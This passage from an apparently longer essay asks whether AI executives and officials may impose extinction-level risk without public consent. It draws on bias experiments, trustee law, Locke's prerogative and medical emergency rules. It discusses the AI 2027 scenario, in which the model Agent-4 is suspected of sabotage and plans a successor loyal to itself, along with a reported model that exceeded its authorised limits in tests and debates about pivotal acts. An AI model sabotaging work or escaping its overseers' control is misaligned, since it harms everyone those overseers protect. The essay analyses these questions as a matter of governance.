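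Babcock and colleagues tested whether people could correct the bias. They gave the lawsuit to 49 pairs of business students and asked both students in 23 of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case. The two sides' predictions differed by an average of $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others. Of the pairs that listed weaknesses, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier research, warning students about the bias had not reduced it. Those who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

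Stark and Milyavsky tried the same exercise with 468 law students from twelve American law schools. Listing weaknesses improved the students' predictions of what a judge would do, but not their views of a fair settlement. They also report that the exercise failed with practising lawyers in real cases, perhaps because those lawyers cared more about the outcome. An AI executive who lists the weaknesses in her case might therefore estimate a danger more accurately but still have a biased view of how much of it she can fairly ask others to bear.

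### Power and other people's point of view

Some critics would add that power itself makes people worse at seeing things as others do. The best-known evidence is a 2006 study in which Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some students to write about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Those who had written about having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly from their own side and backwards to anyone facing them.

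Other researchers have had trouble finding this effect. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists one attempt, in *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), and classes it as a failure. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tested people in a laboratory and American and British participants online. Only the American group's results were in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio, which would be 1 if power made no difference, was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. That is compatible with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

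Writing about power for a few minutes is very different from running a company for ten years, so we can learn little about executives from either the original finding or the failed replications. The case against the leaders' judgment is stronger if it relies on what they stand to gain.

### A larger stake and a higher limit

The limit for the teacher and his granddaughter was g/(r + g), where r is the number of years each had left and g is the number each could gain. Suppose an executive has 40 years left and values success as much as 60 extra years. Ten of those are real years from better medicine, which everybody would get. The other 50 stand for the wealth, influence and satisfaction she would get from having built the AI. Her limit is 60/(40 + 60), or 60%. A shopkeeper in Lagos who also has 40 years left expects only the medicine, so his limit is 10/(40 + 10), or 20%.

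At a risk of 35%, she would go ahead and he would not. She asks herself whether a sensible person would take the chance, finds that she easily would, and concludes that he would too. She is wrong about him, but she hasn't lied or misread any evidence. She may not even think of the fifty years' worth of wealth and influence as a private bonus, because she pictures them as part of success. The false-consensus effect makes this mistake even easier to make.

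The lawsuit experiments suggest that she could also misjudge the risk itself. If the risk is really 35%, but she badly wants the project to go on, her reading of the evidence may lead her to put it at 15%. She would then tell the shopkeeper that the risk was acceptable to him even if she had worked out his limit correctly. Both errors make continuing look more acceptable, so they would not cancel out.

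### Choosing rules for an AI without knowing one's place

Rawls's veil of ignorance was meant to stop people from favouring themselves. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested it on rules for AI in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees for a small bonus, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had good fields, or it could help the worst-off players. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

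In four of the five studies, people who did not know their position chose to help the worst off more often than people who did. In the two largest, with about 890 participants each, their odds of making that choice were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The estimates from the smaller studies were higher but much less certain. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect.

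Weidinger and colleagues also checked whether people stood by their choices. After the game, each participant got a new field and said which rule they would pick next time. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the worst off now had a selfish reason to switch. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. People who chose behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices, and in the first study, mentioning fairness predicted people's choices far better than their attitudes to risk did.

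This is decent evidence that people choose different rules for an AI system when they know what they stand to gain. But the participants lived in Britain, could earn a harvesting bonus of at most £1.50, and had only two rules to choose from. None of them was deciding whether to risk anyone's life. Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked for the AI company DeepMind, suggest further tests in other cultures and in cases where one of the players owns the AI, which would put that player in a position very close to an AI executive's.

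Participants in the veil condition didn't know which field they would get, and some students in the lawsuit didn't know their side. Members of the Oversight Committee would have to pretend not to know their own positions. They can try to imagine being a child in Lima, but they know they aren't one, and the failure of simple warnings about bias suggests that good intentions don't achieve much. They could get some real ignorance by making rules early. If all the AI companies agreed on a stopping threshold before anyone knew which company would reach it first, none of them could shape it to suit its own model.

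### Why a trustee may not profit

Judges have dealt for centuries with people who serve others and are tempted to serve themselves. In English law and systems derived from it, a fiduciary must obey two strict rules. The no-conflict rule bars her from acting where her own interest conflicts, or may well conflict, with her duty. The no-profit rule bars her from keeping a gain she makes through her position. Neither rule applies if the people she serves give fully informed consent, or if the document that appointed her allows what she did.

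The classic case is *Keech v Sandford*, which Lord Chancellor King decided in 1726. A trustee held a lease of the profits of Romford market on behalf of a child. Before it ended, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he could not hold a child to the terms, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. King ordered him to hand over the lease and the profits to the child. He admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", but reasoned that if trustees could keep such leases, they would have less reason to try to renew them for children.

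Nobody had to prove that this trustee had cheated, or that the child could otherwise have got the lease. Later judges explained why good faith is no defence. In *Bray v Ford* (1896), Lord Herschell said that the no-conflict rule rests less on morality than on the danger that a person in such a position will be "swayed by interest rather than by duty". In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor who had acted honestly for a family trust made a good deal of money for both the trust and himself by taking over a company in which the trust held shares. A bare majority of the House of Lords still made him give up his profit, though he could keep a generous payment for his work. Judges look at the position a trustee was in because they can't know his motives, and often he can't either.

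In the English case *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005), a man had deceived two sisters about his contribution when they bought a hotel together. The trial judge found that the sisters would still have gone ahead if he had told the truth, but would have asked for a larger share of the profits. The Court of Appeal made him hand over his whole profit anyway, because the sisters had not actually agreed to it. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), the UK Supreme Court refused to change the law so that fiduciaries could keep profits they would have made even without a breach of duty. A leader who calls herself humanity's trustee and defends her decision by saying that people would have agreed to it is using an argument that these courts reject when ordinary trustees use it to keep a profit.

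The comparison has limits. The legal scholar John Langbein argued in 2005 that the rules for trustees are too strict, and that a trustee should have a defence if she can prove she acted in the beneficiary's best interest. Many conflicts of interest are useful. Companies, for example, give directors shares so that they will want what the shareholders want. Courts usually remedy a trustee's conflict by taking away the profit, which works for a market lease but would be pointless after a catastrophe.

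No court treats the head of an AI company as humanity's trustee. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Under that law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public can't sue directors for neglecting their interests.

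### Money and restraint at the AI companies

The financial stakes at these companies are very large. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation far above the $852 billion investors gave it in March. On paper, someone who owned 0.01% of the company would have gained about $55 million in six months. A source told Reuters in August that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year.

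Some leaders have a different kind of stake. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI, and Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This makes greed a less convincing explanation of what they do. But someone who gives away a fortune still decides where it goes, and neither man has given up the influence and fame that come with success. The students in the mock court came to favour their own side even though they had no money at stake.

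Anthropic has gone back on an important promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it dropped the unconditional pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A serious argument for this change is that everyone may be in more danger if the most careful company stops and a careless one takes its place.

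Outsiders can't easily tell whether that argument persuaded Anthropic on its merits. The company made the promise in 2023, when it had much less to lose by keeping it, and revised it when a pause would have cost billions. A company that reconsiders a safety rule just as the rule becomes expensive is in a similar position to the students who learned their side before reading the file. Anthropic had also learned a lot about AI and its competitors by then, and a company with no stake might have made the same revision. But Anthropic made a change that served its interests at a time when its judgment deserved the least trust.

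There is also evidence on the other side. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. A company that cared only about revenue would have been tempted to release it, especially while seeking $30 billion from investors. OpenAI's two-week pause in August must have cost money too.

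This restraint should make us doubt that the leaders are simply cheating, but it is weaker evidence that their judgment matches other people's. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and after the attack on Hugging Face, another incident could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. Even if OpenAI acted purely out of concern for safety, its decision shows only that there is some level of risk it won't accept. An executive who accepts risks of up to 60% would stop at 70%, and so would a shopkeeper who accepts risks of up to 20%. To tell them apart, we would need to see what the executive does at a risk between those limits, such as 40%.

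Some of the leaders' optimism may also predate their jobs. Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers who predict success for their clients may have chosen the side they already believed in, which is why experiments assign sides at random. Similarly, hopeful people are more likely to go into AI, and in that case their stake in it has not distorted their view. But the people in charge are much more hopeful than the average informed person, so their reactions are a poor guide to everyone else's.

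### Elections and the national lead

Officials usually have less money at stake than executives, but they want to stay in office and they want their country to win. The desire for re-election can favour caution, since most Americans think AI is moving too fast. But the issue is a low priority for voters, and a slowdown might hurt the stock market before the next election, while nobody would see a disaster that it prevented. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though the study estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of damage. An official who neglects a danger for electoral reasons may never notice that he is doing so, because the advice and mail he receives are full of other problems.

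National interest can distort officials' estimates of facts as well as their priorities. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The US Air Force, which would get many of the missiles America built in response, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army or the Navy did. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the likely sites, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force officers were probably sincere. When officials on the Oversight Committee hear that DeepCent is only two months behind, they are also hearing from people whose budgets and careers benefit if the rival is close.

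On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. He may sincerely believe this is good for the United States, but his promise is not evidence of what people in Peru would accept, and he has no electoral reason to find out.

### What the leaders can reply

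A defender can point out that everyone has interests, so if having a stake disqualified people from judging, nobody could judge. A company that has fallen behind would gain if the leaders slowed down. Campaigners need donations, and academics who predict disaster may become famous for it. The shopkeeper in Lagos has interests too, since his limit of 20% comes from what he stands to gain and lose.

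This is true, but stakes differ in size and direction. A hundred people chosen at random would include some who own technology shares, some who fear for their jobs and some with sick children, and their biases would partly cancel out. Ten people from one company and one administration mostly stand to gain from the same thing. The shopkeeper is also speaking for himself. His bias about how much risk to his own life he will accept is not a problem, because the leader is trying to predict what he will accept.

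The danger that leaders say they and their children share with everyone else restrains them much less when they believe that somebody else will build the technology anyway. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if an executive goes ahead, and 18% if she stops and a rival builds the same thing a little later. She and the shopkeeper each have 40 years left, and both get ten more if anybody succeeds. If she is the one who succeeds, she also gets benefits worth another fifty years to her. The shopkeeper can expect 0.80 × 50 = 40 years if she continues and 0.82 × 50 = 41 if she stops, so he wants her to stop. She can expect the equivalent of 0.80 × 100 = 80 years if she continues and 41 if she stops, so stopping would nearly halve what she can expect, even though it would make her slightly less likely to die.

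The best reply is that bias does not prove error. The engineer who earned a commission may have been right that the boiler was about to fail, and an executive who stands to make billions may be right that people would accept the risk. Dismissing her claim because of who she is would be a fallacy. But her stake affects how strongly her word counts as evidence, and we can roughly estimate by how much.

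Suppose we think informed people are as likely to accept a decision as to refuse it. A disinterested expert says they would accept in 90% of the cases where they would, and in 20% of the cases where they would not. Her saying so raises the probability of acceptance from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. An executive with a large stake also says they would accept in 90% of the cases where they would, but in 70% of the cases where they would not. Her saying so raises the probability only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. If she says people would refuse, however, the probability of acceptance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, so her warnings are much stronger evidence than her reassurances. Similarly, Amodei's stake in the AI industry makes him easier to believe when he tells the public that it is moving too fast.

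Premise 4 can therefore be true even if everyone who asserts it is biased. But the trustee claim requires some reason to believe the premise, and the leaders' confidence is a very weak one.

### Disclosure and recusal

The mildest remedy is for leaders to declare their interests, as several of them do, but this may not help much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers may have felt that disclosure entitled them to exaggerate more.

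Judges go further and step aside when they have a stake in a case. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling that Lord Chancellor Cottenham had made in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it, although nobody supposed that the shares had influenced him. If the Oversight Committee followed this rule, OpenBrain's executives could not vote on whether to keep running Agent-4. That would exclude the people who know most about the model and leave the decision to the government employees, who have interests of their own.

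The loss of knowledge is easier to repair than it looks. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties can't decide the case, but an engineer who works for that party can still give evidence. OpenBrain's staff could explain what the probes found and answer hostile questions, then leave the room before the vote. They would still influence the outcome by choosing what to present, so the voters would also need their own experts.

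### Deciders with no stake

Anthropic has built something like this in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of its board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Directors with no shares can weigh a pause without counting what it would cost them. But they work closely with the company's leaders and depend on them for information, and the experience of the law students suggests that people can come to favour a side just by working for it.

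Disinterested decision-makers also need enough power to enforce their decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Except for Ilya Sutskever, who was also a senior researcher at the company, the directors who voted him out were not protecting shares of their own. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many of those employees owned stakes in the company and expected to sell some of them soon at a high price. Their loyalty may have been sincere, and the directors explained their decision badly. Still, employees with large stakes got their way against a mostly disinterested board that had the legal authority to dismiss him.

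A citizens' assembly like the one Landemore proposes would draw its members by lot, so they would have ordinary, varied interests and no careers in the industry to protect. They would also be much closer than any board to the people whose agreement the trustee claim depends on. They would need time to learn, and a company or a government could try to influence them through the choice of their teachers.

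People with a stake in a decision can sometimes be kept from knowing which outcome would benefit them. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* is inspired by Rawls's veil and by research on deliberate ignorance. Orchestras have long held auditions behind a screen so that the judges can't see who is playing. Similarly, safety testers could score a model's behaviour without knowing which company built it. This would work well for judging whether a model had deceived someone in a test, but not for deciding whether to release it, since everyone making that decision would know whose model it was.

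### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies themselves have offered outside scrutiny as a remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators from other organisations, who would work inside the company. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that it is an agreement to "self-police". In early October, the evaluators and the accord still depended on voluntary promises that no court could enforce.

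Whether such evaluators correct a company's bias or come to share it depends on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people check a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they inspected then polluted less.

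AI evaluators who depended on Anthropic for their fees, access and next contract would be more like the auditors under the old system. The Gujarat reforms would be fairly easy to copy, for example through a fund that all the companies pay into and a body that assigns the evaluators. Checking the evaluators' work would be harder, because an inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but there is no comparable way to measure the probability that a model will escape control.

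Evaluators would also have to be free to publish their findings, and someone would have to be able to act on them. Even then, their work would mainly correct the company's estimate of the risk. They might find that a training run carries a 15% chance of disaster when the company had estimated 5%. But they are no better than the executives at judging whether a shopkeeper in Lagos would accept a 5% chance, and if they came to admire the technology they work with, they too might overestimate how much risk he would accept.

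## Deciding for others when there is no time to ask

Independent evaluators need weeks or months and a citizens' assembly needs longer, but a committee that suspects its own AI of sabotage may have to vote this afternoon. The most persuasive defence of the few starts from this shortage of time:

1. A catastrophe is likely unless somebody acts soon.
2. Only a few people are in a position to prevent it.
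3. They can't ask everyone else in time.
4. Waiting is also a choice, and nobody has consented to its results either.

Therefore the few may act without asking.

This argument from necessity doesn't depend on a theory of what informed people would agree to, and its point about waiting is sound. If the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* declines to decide, Agent-4 keeps running. Humanity has not consented to any of the committee's options, so the lack of consent can't by itself show which option is wrong.

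But necessity justifies only the steps needed to avert the danger. If the old boiler leaks gas at two in the morning, the heating engineer may shut off the supply without waking twenty households, but the leak does not entitle her to choose the new boiler and divide the bill.

### Soares on whoever happens to be there

Nate Soares accepts that a competent worldwide collaboration ought to manage the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Since there isn't one, he thinks the job of preventing an existential catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He doubts that a large committee would do better, judging by how such committees perform today.

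Soares also thinks these few people are morally obliged not to settle how the future goes. He thinks they should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their own morality two thousand years ago. Someone who relies on his argument has much less power than Burke's trustee had, because they may stop a disaster but may not decide which values a superintelligent system will serve.

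The weak point is the handover, because the same few people would judge when the danger had passed, and by then they might hold more power than any government ever has. Soares is hopeful because he expects that anyone competent and sane enough to make such a system safe is also more likely to want to give the power back. He adds that the serious researchers he knows are already trying to avoid imposing their own values. That may be true, but other people might be in control, as they are in *AI 2027*.

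Leaving the future open is also less neutral than it sounds, because humanity could then choose something cruel. A person who cares above all about preventing suffering might want to rule out some cruel choices.

### Critch on planning for one decisive act

Shutting down Agent-4 would not stop DeepCent. Some people conclude that the first company to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other project by force. Writers on AI safety call a single intervention this large a "pivotal act". In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch reports hearing the argument from dozens of people. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first company must therefore destroy the others' hardware. Before reaching AGI, it would probably develop other startling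 abilities that it could demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology.

Critch also thinks that merely planning such an act does harm and makes the emergency it is meant to address more likely. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, who might come to distrust each other too. Rivals who heard of the plan would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Once the company had the technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

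Critch does want humanity to have ways of shutting down an out-of-control AI system, such as devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI companies to plan them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published two months later, he suggests that several states and companies could each put part of such a shutdown system in place, so that no single institution would impose it on the world.

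Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on that post that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer on earth and what would happen to countries that refused. A commenter on Critch's earlier post objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that the people Critch criticises are pessimistic about persuading global institutions rather than reasoning badly.

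Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. The calls for a slower pace and the White House accord that followed the attack on Hugging Face are roughly the kind of response Critch hoped that evidence would produce. But the accord was voluntary, roughly as the pessimists would have predicted.

### Saunders on asking as widely as possible

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams trying to make very capable AI safe, and resigned after losing trust in its leadership. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), he accepts that time can run out. His leading principle is to seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as the circumstances allow. For a risk to the whole world, that authority would ideally come from the public and people in other countries as well as one's own legislature. The search may stop when going further would take too long or give away too many secrets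 to an enemy, or when no realistic process would be more legitimate.

Saunders does not always accept secrecy as a justification. Leaders who cite it should be able to describe a specific threat based on current intelligence, and they can often ask about hypothetical cases in advance without revealing anything. At the very least, somebody without a conflict of interest must take part in the decision. He would not rely even on the people who have worked hardest to make the system safe, because it is hard to think critically about something's dangers while building it.

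On this view, necessity is a matter of degree, and a shortage of time excuses the Oversight Committee only from asking the people it could not have reached. The group it consults could be any size between ten people and eight billion. The committee can't hold a world referendum this week, but it could brief the leaders of both parties in Congress and telephone a dozen heads of government.

Saunders also thinks nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, and that ten times might be, if the decision-makers are confident that they have not made a tenfold mistake. With a tenfold margin, the earlier condition for continuing becomes (1 − p)B > 10pL, or

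p < B/(B + 10L).

The committee member thought a takeover would be nine times as bad as keeping the lead would be good, so her limit on the risk of takeover was 10%. The stricter rule lowers her limit to 1/91, or about 1.1%, so she should vote to stop if the agreed risk is 5%.

A defender can object that this margin favours inaction, when waiting is also a choice. Saunders admits that he fears the harms of action more where a failure would be unrecoverable. If losing to DeepCent would be unrecoverable too, stopping might also fail his test. His answer is to check whether the race is as close as people fear and to try the alternatives seriously, including negotiation that seems unlikely to work. In *AI 2027*, China has an interest in an arms control treaty by August, but its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere, so the committee can't reasonably argue in October that diplomacy has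 failed.

### Locke's prerogative

The English philosopher John Locke called acting first and answering for it later "prerogative". In chapter 14 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he defines it as the power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". He argues that this power is needed because legislators can't foresee everything, are not always in session, and are too numerous to act quickly. His example is a fire that will spread unless someone pulls down an innocent man's house next door.

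Locke says that where the law gives no direction, the ruler may use his discretion "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled". Abraham Lincoln did something similar in April 1861, when the American Civil War began while Congress was not in session. He enlarged the army, allowed the military to hold people without a court hearing, and called Congress to meet on 4 July. Congress approved his military orders that August but did not authorise the detentions until 1863.

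In *AI 2027*, Congress is already sending subpoenas. Locke would let the committee do only what can't wait for Congress. That might include switching Agent-4 off, but hardly a policy of running it at almost full speed. Locke also reserves prerogative for a ruler acting for his own people. Company executives hold no such office, and American officials don't hold it over people in other countries, such as Peru.

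Locke expected the people to judge prerogative by whether it did them good or harm, and his definition of it includes their "acquiescing in it when so done". But he saw that a ruler who decides when the legislature meets can keep it from judging him. Lincoln, for example, gave himself eleven weeks before Congress met. Locke says the people then have no judge on earth and can only "appeal to heaven", meaning resist by force. They could resist a king that way, but if the gamble on Agent-4 fails, everyone may be dead or unable to resist.

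Acting without asking could be dangerous even if it succeeded. Locke repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes have been the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors treat what the good ones did as a precedent. Similarly, if a careful company acted alone and saved the world, a less careful company could cite that to justify acting alone too.

### The emergency rule in medicine

Medicine has the most exact rules for acting without consent. Catherine Shine, aged 29, went to Massachusetts General Hospital in March 1990 with a severe asthma attack, on condition that she receive only oxygen. The emergency doctor decided she needed a breathing tube. She refused and tried to run away with her sister, but a doctor and a security guard caught them. Staff strapped her down, and about 45 minutes later the doctor began putting in the tube. The trial judge told the jury that patients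 have no right to refuse treatment in a life-threatening emergency. In *Shine v. Vega* (1999), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial.

The court drew on an earlier case, *Canterbury v. Spence*, for much of the rule. A doctor may treat without consent only if:

- the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent;
- harm from not treating is imminent and outweighs the harm the treatment threatens;
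- there is no time to get a relative's consent.

A competent patient's refusal stands even if she may die as a result, and the doctor must prove that the emergency exception to consent applies. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, adds further conditions in *Decision making and consent*. Doctors may give only treatment that is immediately necessary, and must choose the option that least restricts the patient's future choices. If the patient regains the capacity to decide, the doctors must explain what they did and why.

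A vote to keep Agent-4 running would be hard to justify under these rules, because the people it endangers are conscious. The GMC tells doctors to presume that a conscious patient can decide, even in an emergency. These people may not understand neural networks, but most patients don't understand anaesthetics either, and doctors still have to explain them. A better defence of the vote is that humanity as a whole is a little like the unconscious patient, because it has no single voice and no procedure for finding one in time.

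If so, the committee has to look for the equivalent of a relative. Shine's father was a doctor who had treated her as a child, and was on the telephone from England. By the emergency doctor's own account, her father asked him to wait, and the emergency doctor deliberately didn't tell Shine that her father opposed the tube. The committee also has people it could call, in Congress and in foreign governments. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment to exclude internal use, so the British government learned nothing.

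Some of the people the committee could call have already refused. India, Israel, Russia and China have joined the European leaders in demanding a pause. LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception* explains that the law presumes an unconscious patient would want care because a reasonable person would, but drops the presumption once she has given notice that she refuses. The committee has had plenty of such notice, although China may want a pause mainly to catch up and no government speaks for all its people.

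Imminence is harder to assess. If DeepCent is two months behind, the committee has more time than an emergency doctor, but less than a treaty usually takes. OpenBrain's experts also disagree about which option threatens the greater harm, so the committee could hardly prove that continuing is safer.

A vote to halt does much better, because Agent-4 already runs the company's cybersecurity and any danger it poses is already present. A halt also leaves more choices open, many of those who could speak for others are asking for one, and the committee could explain it to people who would be alive to answer. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, so the committee could not be sure a halt was necessary, but a doctor who suspects an allergy may likewise stop a drug before the test results arrive.

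### Emergencies that people saw coming

Emergency rules are for surprises, but people in AI have discussed this emergency for years. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI, which makes sense only if the company foresaw a dangerous race. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a person who acts carefully once an emergency has arisen may still be liable for the wrongful conduct "which had produced the emergency" (quoted in Dog Bite Law's *Sudden Emergency Doctrine*).

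Suppose the engineer had known for two years that the boiler was failing. On the night it leaks, she should still shut off the gas, since her neighbours should not die for her negligence. But the lack of time that night doesn't excuse her for not holding a meeting in the two years before. If emergencies gave people wider powers, anyone who wanted those powers would have a reason not to prepare for them.

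Medicine treats foreseeable incapacity differently from sudden incapacity. According to another LSU Law page, the main abuse of the emergency exception is using it for patients who have long been unable to consent and should have a legal guardian. The closest model for AI may be research on emergency treatments. Researchers who test a treatment for cardiac arrest know that unconscious patients will arrive, but not who they will be. The US regulation *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* lets them enrol these patients without consent if they first consult representatives of the local community and publish the risks. They also need a review board's approval, an independent committee to monitor the data, and a plan to try to reach each patient's representative while treatment could still work.

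When the Food and Drug Administration proposed these rules, some people objected that consulting a community would be impossible. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) kept the requirement anyway. Consulting the world about AI would be much harder. But a company could publish a plan a year ahead for what it would do if a model seemed to be sabotaging its work, including which outsiders it would call. It could then revise the plan in response to objections.

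*AI 2027* includes a small amount of such planning. In August, officials and OpenBrain agree to set up an emergency system for shutting down datacentres where anyone detects something suspicious. By October, the safety team has detected a lot that is suspicious, and the committee is debating whether to continue. A vote to continue would go against the spirit of a rule that the committee's own side made when the question was still hypothetical.

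Companies can fairly reply that they have warned governments for years and that governments have done little. A company that sought outside authority and couldn't get it has a better excuse than one that never tried. Companies' record of seeking it is mixed. Saunders criticises Anthropic for persuading California's legislators in 2024 to drop a proposed state agency that could have represented the public in high-risk decisions. Anthropic had argued that the agency's mandate was too vague and that it might harm smaller developers. Saunders thinks Anthropic should have tried to improve the agency or proposed a better one, though he credits the company with some good faith for calling the amended bill feasible.

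### Acts that keep choices open

Hypothetical consent may be a weak ground for authority, but it is still evidence in favour of a short halt over a deployment that nobody can reverse. The retired teacher and his granddaughter disagree about the gamble, but both have reason to accept a two-week halt to check Agent-4 and ask other people. The committee can justify the halt without knowing whether people count future generations or how much they value a thousand-year life, but it would have to guess both to justify deployment.

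If DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, OpenBrain could halt for two weeks and still be about six weeks ahead.

Delay can also lead to deaths. If success would end all death at once, which is a very generous assumption, about 2.4 million people would die because of a two-week halt, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. With eight billion people at risk, the halt would still save more lives on average if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points (2.4 million ÷ 8 billion). A one-year halt would lead to 62 million deaths and would have to lower the probability by about 0.8 points. Very modest progress could therefore justify two weeks of checking, but justifying a year would take considerably more.

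These averages are no comfort to a woman with leukaemia who has ten days to live. If Agent-4 could cure her this week, the halt is irreversible for her, and she would surely not consent to it. One can answer that a patient may not demand a treatment that endangers everybody else on the ward. I think most people would accept that answer, perhaps even some who were dying, but it does not reduce her loss. Because the number of people in her position grows every day, a halt needs a purpose and a date for review.

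It is also easy to mislabel an act as reversible. A company that destroyed its rivals' chips might say it was only buying time, but it would have taken control of the technology and perhaps started a war. A long halt could let DeepCent take a lead that nobody could reverse. Continuing to use Agent-4 inside the company might not look like a decision, but in *AI 2027* the model plans to build a successor loyal to itself, so each week of ordinary work could close off choices. A useful test is whether people who object later would still have the means to undo the act.

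### Approval after the event

People who act for others without asking often expect thanks afterwards, as the man on the bridge might thank you once he learned that it was unstable. Suppose the committee keeps Agent-4 running, all goes well, and a year later 95% of people say they are glad. If failure would have killed everyone, this poll could take place only after a success, and the result would be 95% whether the risk had been 1% or 90%. Later approval therefore shows that people like the result, but not that the risk was acceptable.

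A partial disaster would also distort the poll. If 30% of people died and 70% of the survivors approved, those approving would be only 49% of the people the committee had put at risk (0.7 × 0.7), and nobody could ask the dead. The American rule on emergency research addresses this problem on a small scale. If a patient dies before researchers can contact anybody, they must give the family information about the study where feasible, but after human extinction there would be no family to inform.

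The act may also have changed the minds of the people who judge it. Survivors would be living in a world the winners had built, and might learn about the vote from an AI system the winners had trained. The leaked evaluations in *AI 2027* describe an AI with extraordinary powers of persuasion. Even without deception, people get used to things, and those born afterwards would have known nothing else. Approval is worth more when it comes from evidence, as when the man watches the bridge collapse, than when the decision-maker has shaped his opinions.

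Rescuers also cannot count on gratitude. Catherine Shine left hospital the day after her treatment, but according to her family she had nightmares, could not work for months and swore never to go to a hospital again. When she had another severe attack in July 1992, she did not want to go. Her brother called an ambulance after she lost consciousness, and she died two days later. Her father argued that the first treatment had caused the fear of hospitals that led to her death. Under the Massachusetts court's rule, the doctor would have needed her consent to the first treatment if she was able to give it, even if she had been grateful afterward.

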